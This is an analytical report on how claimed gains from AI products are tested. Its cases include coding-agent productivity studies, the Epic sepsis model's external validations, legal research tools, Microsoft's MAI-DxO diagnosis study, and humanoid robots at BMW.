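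Estimates based on logs of people's conversations with AI depend less on memory. METR studied 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff produced with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the person spent with the agent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across people.

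METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. In only 34 comparisons, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and they were usually too high. The judge counted work that people abandoned without complaint, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid an earlier one. The method for counting time probably also overstates the gain, because half an hour spent reading code without typing counts as no time. In a check on eight pieces of work, about 47% of the estimated time was for things the person wouldn't have done without AI.

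Transcripts also leave out the rest of the job. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with AI, at a speed factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an overall factor of 2.5. But if the person also spent four hours on each before AI, that earlier day's work would now take five hours, a factor of only 1.6. The overall factor depends on which day's work is measured, even though AI makes coding four times faster in both cases.

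The highest factor in the study belonged to someone who typically ran more than two agents at once. Working in parallel may bring a real gain that METR's experiments tended to miss because they timed one task at a time. The extra agents may also have been doing less valuable work, which is hard to judge from a transcript because it shows that an agent built a dashboard but not whether anyone needed it.

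### Counting code

AI companies often measure their own progress by how much code they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day, on average, as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this represents. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which combines coding with everything else a researcher does. If coding took a share *β* of the time before AI, code output rises by a factor *M*, and other work stays the same, then research output rises by a factor of

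*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is √8, or 2.83. Kwa shows that *U* barely depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work. Over a broad range of assumptions, it stays between 2.75 and 2.91. The speedup needed to explain the eightfold output does depend on substitution. It is smaller if code substitutes well, because researchers will have moved most of their time into coding, and much larger if code substitutes poorly, because they will have moved away from coding.

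The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa set at half after asking people what seemed reasonable. At 30%, *U* would be 8^0.3, or 1.87. The result also depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers *U* to about 2.1 if half the time is spent coding, or 1.6 if 30% is.

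Kwa replies that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth. AI probably already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person then more than tripled in two quarters. This is a good argument against wordiness as the explanation but a weaker one against Cadillac tasks, which should become more common as code gets easier to produce. Kwa estimates that AI coding agents have raised researchers' output about 2.5 times. He presents this as a personal opinion that some METR colleagues disagree with.

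In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. That could be consistent with a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, the pace rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55, so a 2.83-fold increase in output would multiply the overall pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference.

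Code that a company publishes is easier to examine. Epoch AI analysed the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. For 41 core contributors, it added up the estimates for each contributor's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier.

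The starting figure comes from only 101 working days, and the share fell to about 1% in the second half of 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. On a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so changes near the 24-hour threshold may be misclassified. The trend is more reliable than the level if the models' errors stayed the same over time, but the errors may have changed if the code became wordier. Epoch AI describes the figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

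Counts of output also leave out extra work and problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. A company that counted only pull requests would still record a clear success. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of these changes AI caused.

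### How AI companies describe their own speed

Google has described its progress with AI coding in two ways, neither of which is an estimate of productivity. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Google also said that AI agents and developers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. The first figure measures how widely Google uses AI, and the second describes a single project that the company chose to mention.

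Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with AI generating 75% of the code, because a person can direct a change without typing any of it.

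On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to the laboratory's faster releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remarks to the Financial Times.

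The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Google had released more models by November, and AI could be a major factor in progress even if progress is no faster than before, for instance because advances are getting harder to find. The audiences also differed, and a company has reason to find little acceleration in a report about risk but to stress it in an interview about how well it is competing. The October report deserves more weight because it contains a specific finding about the whole research process, while "a major factor" specifies neither the size of the effect nor a baseline. Outsiders can't verify either statement without Google's internal data.

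### Experiments that could still work

METR has suggested several ways to fix the experiments. It could pay more and keep them short so that fewer people refuse to take part, but the cost rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 in one group and $3,000 in the other. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but would make the experiments artificial, as the first Copilot trial was.

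Experiments can also assign people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. This stops people from choosing tasks to suit the tool, but differences between them add a lot of noise. The three-company study, which assigned individuals and teams, had a confidence interval 40 percentage points wide with 4,867 developers. METR's first trial, which assigned tasks, had an interval 37 points wide with only 16 developers. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things and low uptake of the tool made the larger study less precise.

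Employers are in a better position than METR to run these trials, because they decide what their staff work on. They can also avoid most refusals by giving a random half of their developers the new version of an AI tool while the rest keep the current one, so that nobody has to go back to working without AI. This shows whether the upgrade is worth its price, which is the question most buyers now face, but it can't test a vendor's claim about savings over unaided work. Multiplying the results from successive upgrades would give a rough figure for the total gain since the first trial, but the errors would build up with each step.

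## Academic replication of products already on sale

Employers have little reason to publish the trials they run on their own staff, so much of the public evidence about particular products comes from university researchers. They usually rely on external validation, testing a finished product on data or at sites its maker did not use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* contrasts this with internal validation, in which developers test a model on unseen cases from their own dataset. Those cases come from the same hospitals, years and groups of patients as the ones the model learned from.

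Researchers get the version of the product that customers use. They run it on cases from a new site, determine the right answer for each case without relying on the product's output, and calculate the accuracy measure the maker advertised. If their figure differs from the maker's, they check whether the cases, the definition of a right answer, or the product explains the difference.

### The Epic sepsis model

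Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model using records of 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

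Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with what happened in about 38,500 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

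In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

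A later Michigan study of the same version shows how much the timing matters. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, and the researchers think the model's predictions were partly based on signs of that suspicion in the records. If so, many of its warnings were about patients doctors were already worried about.

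At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without it (its specificity). Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic replied that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that should come before use.

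A higher threshold reduces false alarms. Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, cites Epic figures showing that 16% of alarms were true at a low threshold and 50% at a high one. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and the model was already missing 67% of sepsis patients, a share that a higher threshold could only increase. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. A better objection is that the model had not been tuned.

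### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. Take 1,000 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The model flags 33% of the 70 patients with sepsis, or 23. It also flags 17% of the 930 without it, or 158. Of its 181 alarms, 23 are true, which is 13%. (The researchers' 12% is slightly lower mainly because the actual rate of sepsis was 6.6%.) In general,

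share of true alarms = *s* × *p* / [*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the condition. The table applies this to the Michigan figures and to a much better model:

| Prevalence | True alarms, sensitivity 33% and specificity 83% | True alarms, sensitivity 60% and specificity 96% |
|---|---|---|
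| 1% | 2% | 13% |
| 2% | 4% | 23% |
| 7% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 79% |

A true-alarm share of 13% can therefore come from a weak model where sepsis is fairly common or from a good one where it is rare. A vendor that measures this share among very sick patients will overstate it for a hospital with healthier patients, even if the model works equally well in both places.

### Epic's second version

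Epic started developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) records that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

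The advertised accuracy of Epic's updated sepsis model held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92. They also ran the old version silently on the same patients, where it scored 0.65 to 0.84, so a change in the patients can't explain the improvement. The researchers worked at hospitals that use the model, and two of them had co-written the critical 2021 study.

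To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| Health system | AUC | Prevalence of sepsis | Specificity | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
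| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

At MetroHealth, the model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a larger share of its alarms were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before staff had a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of all sepsis cases.

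The alerts may also have influenced which patients the study counted as having sepsis. Under its definition, a patient had sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, so this effect was probably small. A larger problem is that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

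### Legal research tools

In law, the best-known external test is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which examined AI research assistants that vendors sold as free of invented citations. Researchers at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to three such products and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They preregistered the questions, putting them on record before the test so that they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. They even left out two examples from their earlier trials. They then checked by hand whether each answer was correct and faithful to its sources.

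LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. For 200 independent questions, the 95% intervals would be about 58% to 72% and 35% to 49%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. By this definition, an answer that cites a real case but misstates the court's decision is a hallucination. The results therefore contradict a claim that the tools don't hallucinate, but not a narrower promise that every case they cite exists. A lawyer could easily mistake that promise for the broader claim.

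The researchers wrote the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so lawyers with routine questions may have seen fewer errors. The figures are also too old to use in choosing a product now, and the law firms' later test of legal research didn't cover the largest legal publishers.

### How large the gap usually is

The first Epic model lost between 17% and 24% of its advertised AUC at Michigan, an unusually large drop. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of AI for reading medical images, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Another review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, found that 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse.

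A small average drop in sensitivity can hide large differences between models. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* combined 29 studies of models that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease. Average sensitivity was 92% in the studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the sensitivity in a new external study would probably fall anywhere from 32% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

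*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* gives examples that suggest why some models do worse on new data. A model that reads brain scans was 96.4% accurate on its original data and 98.2% on scans from another hospital. One that used handwriting and movement fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on speakers of a language left out of its training. A voice model's AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. A model may learn features of a language, microphone or clinic that happen to correlate with the disease in its training data but not elsewhere.

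These reviews mostly cover research models, so they can't show the average gap for products on sale. They may also miss some of the worst failures, because developers who expected a poor result had a reason to skip external validation. Only 31% of the studies in each of the radiology and lupus reviews used it.

A vendor's involvement in the test might widen the gap further, but the evidence on Epic can't show whether it does, because the hospitals differed as well as the testers. The range of 0.76 to 0.83 for Epic's first model came from Epic's documents and from results it reported together with hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Evidence that the same model performs differently from one hospital to another prompted a study of nine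 hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

For AI agents, the research often doesn't measure what vendors claim. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed 84 papers that evaluate agents. Of these, 83% reported technical measures, but only 30% assessed economic effects and only 15% combined technical measures with measures centred on users. Most of the papers could therefore neither confirm nor refute a productivity claim. The review is evidence that such claims lack support, but not that they are false.

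### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates AI models to work like a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its ideas as results arrive. 박 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and web searches, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

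Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new study addressed the first objection by letting physicians look things up, which by itself narrowed the gap from 61 percentage points to 47. They still worked alone, and Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, who weren't in the comparison.

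Repeating the study on more cases of the same kind would add little. By the usual sample-size formula, about 13 independent cases per group can detect a difference between 83% and 36%, although a replication would need more to average out differences between doctors. A better replication would use fewer cases and change the conditions.

The choice of patients is the most important condition to change. Every journal case has a known final diagnosis, so the test can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. If the system detected 83% of patients with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and wrongly diagnosed that disease in 1% of everyone else, fewer than 1% of its diagnoses of the disease would be right. An outside team should include ordinary patients, some of whom need no treatment. It should also use unpublished cases, because the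 journal's may be in the models' training data. In the earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) held out the 56 most recent cases to guard against this, but newer models may have trained on those too.

The simulated patient also needs replacing. Nori and colleagues had a language model answer questions after reading the whole case, including the diagnosis. If someone ordered a test missing from the published case, the model invented a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found none that revealed the diagnosis. That is reassuring, but real patients forget things, and real test results can be late or unclear.

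OpenAI's o3 model graded the diagnoses, and the best version of the system also ran on o3. Microsoft's own physicians re-graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on only five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. This makes it unlikely that o3 favoured the system, but outside physicians should repeat the grading without knowing which diagnoses came from the AI.

A replication should also test the underlying model by itself. In the 2025 version, o3 alone scored 78.6%, at an estimated $7,850 per case for visits and tests. With Microsoft's system, it scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184. The system therefore mainly saved money when it ran on o3, though it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Sizov reports that much of the improvement in the new study also came from stronger underlying models.

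Some academic work supports the general finding. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on tasks that included real emergency cases, and that it matched or often outperformed doctors. But HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible ones, which guides the choice of tests. Neither study tested MAI-DxO.

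Microsoft and Beth Israel have begun a study of real patients, and Microsoft plans to share its scoring code with researchers. The code will make replication easier, but a team that reuses Microsoft's cases, simulated patient and grader will repeat any errors in them.

### What gets in the way

Contracts can stop researchers from publishing what they find. Luma AI's terms of service, for example, ban publishing benchmarks. Even without a ban, outsiders may not be able to see the claim they want to check. The Michigan researchers complained that vendors keep performance figures in confidential documents. Epic replied that its customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures, but this doesn't help a researcher at an institution that isn't a customer. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic for the company's figures on the second version.

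Researchers also need suitable cases and people to judge them. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study shared no patient data, so each analysed its own and the team combined the results. Grading legal tools takes a lot of work, as it does in customers' own tests, because 200 questions put to four products produce 800 answers for someone to read. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, but warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models.

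Customisation makes it harder to tell which product a study tested. Epic's second sepsis model needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60% of cases. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. A good result at one hospital supports the vendor's general claim, but another hospital still has to check its own version.

Online products can change during a test. If a vendor replaces the model behind a legal assistant after researchers have asked half their questions, the final score describes neither version. Researchers can watch for this by repeating a few questions several times a day and looking for a lasting shift in the answers, but they can't test the old version once the vendor has withdrawn it.

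Many results arrive late even when everything goes well. The first independent test of Epic's original sepsis model appeared about three years after the model's release, and the first large test of the second version took three and a half years. Microsoft's own study was out of date when it appeared, because its best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the month before. But customers don't always switch to new versions as quickly as vendors release them. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original model.

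## Testing robots, from demonstration video to factory floor

Researchers can test a sepsis model on hospital records and a legal assistant from a web browser. To test a robot, they need the robot itself, a place to run it, and a person to put the objects back after every attempt. Few outsiders have all three, so they often have to judge a new robot by its maker's videos.

### What a video leaves out

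A video can prove only that a robot did something once, and sometimes not even that, because a person may have been steering it off camera. Developers have a good reason to operate robots remotely, since many robots learn from recordings of people controlling them. But a company that trains robots this way also has plenty of footage of remotely controlled robots that appear to be acting on their own.

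Showing only the best take makes a robot look more reliable than it is, even when no person is controlling it. A robot that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Playing footage at four times normal speed makes an 84-second job appear to take 21 seconds. Ending the video early can hide a failure to finish. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot models, the software that turns camera images and instructions into movements. One model got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7.

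The arrangement of the scene can matter even more. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same objects, task and model, the measured success rate can swing between 0% and 100% from one test to the next. Much depends on who sets out the objects. When a model's own developers ran the test, they adjusted the positions after each attempt, in a seemingly random way, until the robot did better. Someone making a video can look for these favourable positions, which the paper calls "sweet spots", without any witnesses.

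The maker also picks which tasks to show. The best model in RoboChallenge succeeded in about 43% of its attempts across 30 tabletop tasks. It had ten attempts at each task, and it always succeeded at stacking bowls, stacking blocks and turning on a tap, but never at wiping a table, watering a plant or making a sandwich. A video of only the first three tasks would make it look like a finished product.

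Five measurements fill most of these gaps:

| Measurement | Definition | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Time from the start of one job to the start of the next, including pauses | Sped-up or trimmed footage |
| Success per cycle | Share of all the cycles started that end correctly | Selected takes |
| Intervention rate | How often a person has to help, correct or take over | Remote operation and rescues |
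| Uptime | Share of scheduled time in which the robot is fit to work | Breakdowns and charging |
| Throughput against a person | Correct parts per hour, next to a worker's at the same station | A robot that works but is too slow to be useful |

None of them reveals a prepared scene. For that, someone other than the maker has to choose the starting positions.

### Why reliability matters more than speed

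Robots in factories repeat short cycles all day, so even a small failure rate leads to many failures. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid (human-shaped) robot that loaded metal parts for welding. The job had a required cycle time of 84 seconds and a target of more than 99% success. At exactly 99%, one cycle in a hundred would fail, or about one every 2.3 hours.

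The table extends this to other success rates, for a robot that works without a break and whose failures are independent:

| Success per cycle | Average time between failures | Failures per ten-hour shift | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 minutes | 43 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2.3 hours | 4.3 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 23 hours | 0.4 | 65% |
| 99.99% | 233 hours | 0.04 | 96% |

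How much a failure disrupts production depends on who fixes it. A robot that notices a crooked part and picks it up again loses a few seconds. If a person has to walk over and reset the machine, the factory must keep someone nearby, and ten robots at 99% would need that person every 14 minutes. Figure's target was zero interventions per shift. A robot that barely met the 99% target would have to correct all four of its mistakes itself to meet the intervention target too.

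Suppose each failure stops work for ten minutes. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time spends 8,400 seconds on a hundred cycles and loses 600 to its one failure, so it produces 99 good results in 9,000 seconds. A robot that works twice as fast but succeeds only 90% of the time would look far more impressive in a one-minute video. However, it spends 4,200 seconds on its hundred cycles and loses 6,000 to its ten failures, so it produces only 90 good results in 10,200 seconds.

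### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure and BMW announced a commercial agreement in January 2024. The first trial of Figure's robot, at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, lasted several weeks. Torka's BMW press release, *Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg*, called the trial a success but added in the last paragraph that no Figure robots were then at the plant and that there was no definite timetable for bringing any there.

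In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*). The robot was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. It moved to live production some time in March, still as a single robot doing the same task.

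The spokesperson wouldn't say whether several robots took turns, so Figure may have had more than one machine there. Even if it did, a robot that practises one task while the line is idle is not performing end-to-end operations. Neither Adcock nor Figure answered Fortune's questions.

Adcock then posted a video of the robot at work and wrote that it was not a test, which by then was true. A second robot stood idle beside the first, and BMW would not tell Del Rey whether it was a spare or a prop. The video showed what the robot could do, but only the customer could say how many robots were working, for how many hours and on what range of tasks.

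When Figure retired this model, it published totals for what it called an 11-month deployment. The robot had worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and "contributed to" more than 30,000 cars. In an early 2026 press release, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, Torka repeated these totals but put the period at ten months. BMW's endorsement makes it unlikely that Figure invented the numbers, but it is a second measurement only if BMW did its own counting.

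### What the totals imply

The robot averaged 72 parts per running hour (90,000 parts in 1,250 hours). The job required three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 per hour. The actual average was therefore 56% of the required rate, equivalent to three parts every 150 seconds.

This doesn't prove that the robot was too slow, because neither company defines a running hour. If the hours include time spent waiting for the welding machines or for a stopped line, the robot may have met the 84-second requirement whenever it had work to do. Otherwise, the robot either took much longer than required or failed often.

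Ninety thousand parts for 30,000 cars is three per car, so the claim that the robot "contributed to the production" of those cars appears to mean that it loaded three pieces of sheet metal for each one. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, which one robot could work in 25 weeks. This total fits BMW's account of one robot at a time better than it fits a fleet.

The reported hours also leave the robot's uptime unclear. Ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months would total about 2,150 hours, which is more than the reported figure. Either the robot worked daily for only about six of the ten months, or it ran for less than 60% of its scheduled time. Figure's report mentions "six months of daily runtime", which favours the first explanation.

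Figure could settle most of this by publishing its count of interventions. Its report gives targets for success and interventions but not the rates the robot achieved. The company presumably has the count, because the report refers to "every intervention logged". About 30,000 cycles would give a very precise result. If 300 cycles had failed, the failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 1.1%.

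BMW's press release says the project showed "measurable added value" but doesn't give the measurement. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) says the two companies began a second project in June 2026 with a newer robot, Figure 03. The robot picks unsorted parts out of containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes the task in detail but also gives no performance figures.

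Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told reporters that month that the robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast", according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He gave no number, but he had little reason to understate the performance of a project in his own department.

Humanoids can also be compared with simpler machines, not just with people. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that factories can often automate jobs like sorting parts more simply and cheaply without humanoids. A humanoid that matched a worker's speed could still be a bad purchase if a fixed machine did the job for less. The same comparison will matter to Mercedes-Benz, which is testing humanoids from Apptronik for similar work, and to Hyundai, which plans to use humanoids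 from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics.

BMW has a sensible procedure for testing robots before it relies on them, because each stage can expose problems that the previous one could not. It first assesses a robot on paper, then tries it on real BMW tasks in the manufacturer's laboratory, then runs a short test in a factory, and finally starts a pilot. A wheeled humanoid from Hexagon had its first factory test in Leipzig in December 2025, and BMW scheduled another for April 2026 and a pilot for that summer. Outsiders would learn more if BMW published the pass marks and the results.

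### Why twenty trials are not enough

Laboratories publish success rates more readily than factories do, but usually from few attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives 77% to 103%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

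[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 18 successes in 20, this gives a success rate of 70% to 97%. At an 84-second cycle, a robot would fail about every five minutes at the bottom of that range and about every 47 minutes at the top, both far short of Figure's target.

More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. With 50, it is still generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to the Toyota Research Institute's project page for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. Running that many is exhausting in a laboratory where someone resets the scene by hand, but a factory robot with an 84-second cycle completes 300 cycles in seven hours.

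Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. In their own study (TRI LBM Team, 2025), they tested whether a robot learns a new task more easily if it has first trained on hundreds of others. To get more reliable results, they ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition.

They grouped the trials into bundles. In each bundle, every model attempted the same starting arrangement of objects once, in random order. The tester didn't know which model was controlling the robot. Between attempts, the tester laid a picture of the starting arrangement over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Changes in the light or wear on the robot therefore affected all the models about equally, and the tester couldn't give a preferred model an easier start.

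The people who score robot trials make mistakes, so their scoring needs checking too. Other staff reviewed about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those reviewed. That error is small for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it would be larger than the failure rate of a robot that is supposed to fail in 1% of cycles.

The broadly trained models did better overall and needed three to five times less data to learn a new task. But even with 50 trials each, the advantage was statistically clear on only two of three familiar real-world tasks in ordinary conditions. This was a first-party check, since the institute tested its own models. Blinding removed one way to favour them, and the team released the outcome of each trial in the dataset *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models*, so outsiders can redo the statistics.

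### Blind comparisons and shared robots

Outsiders who can't buy a robot can sometimes test a model on someone else's. The companies Dexmal and Hugging Face set up RoboChallenge, which put ten robots online for this purpose. Developers run their models on their own computers and control the robots over the internet. RoboChallenge's staff set out the objects, using the same picture-matching method as Toyota's researchers, so developers can't look for the positions where their models work best.

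But Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check what is running at the developer's end. A developer could use a different model from the one named, or have a person steer the robot remotely, as could happen in a demonstration video. *RoboDojo* (2026), a similar service with three types of robot, partly addresses this problem. Its own system computes the scores, and developers who want a place on its public leaderboard must release exactly what it tested so that others can try to reproduce the result.

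Another weakness of fixed tasks is that developers can prepare for them. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let testers at seven universities choose their own tasks, using the same type of robot arm. A central server first assigned each tester two models without revealing which they were. The tester then arranged any scene they liked and wrote an instruction. They ran both models from the same starting position, scored each one's progress and recorded which was better.

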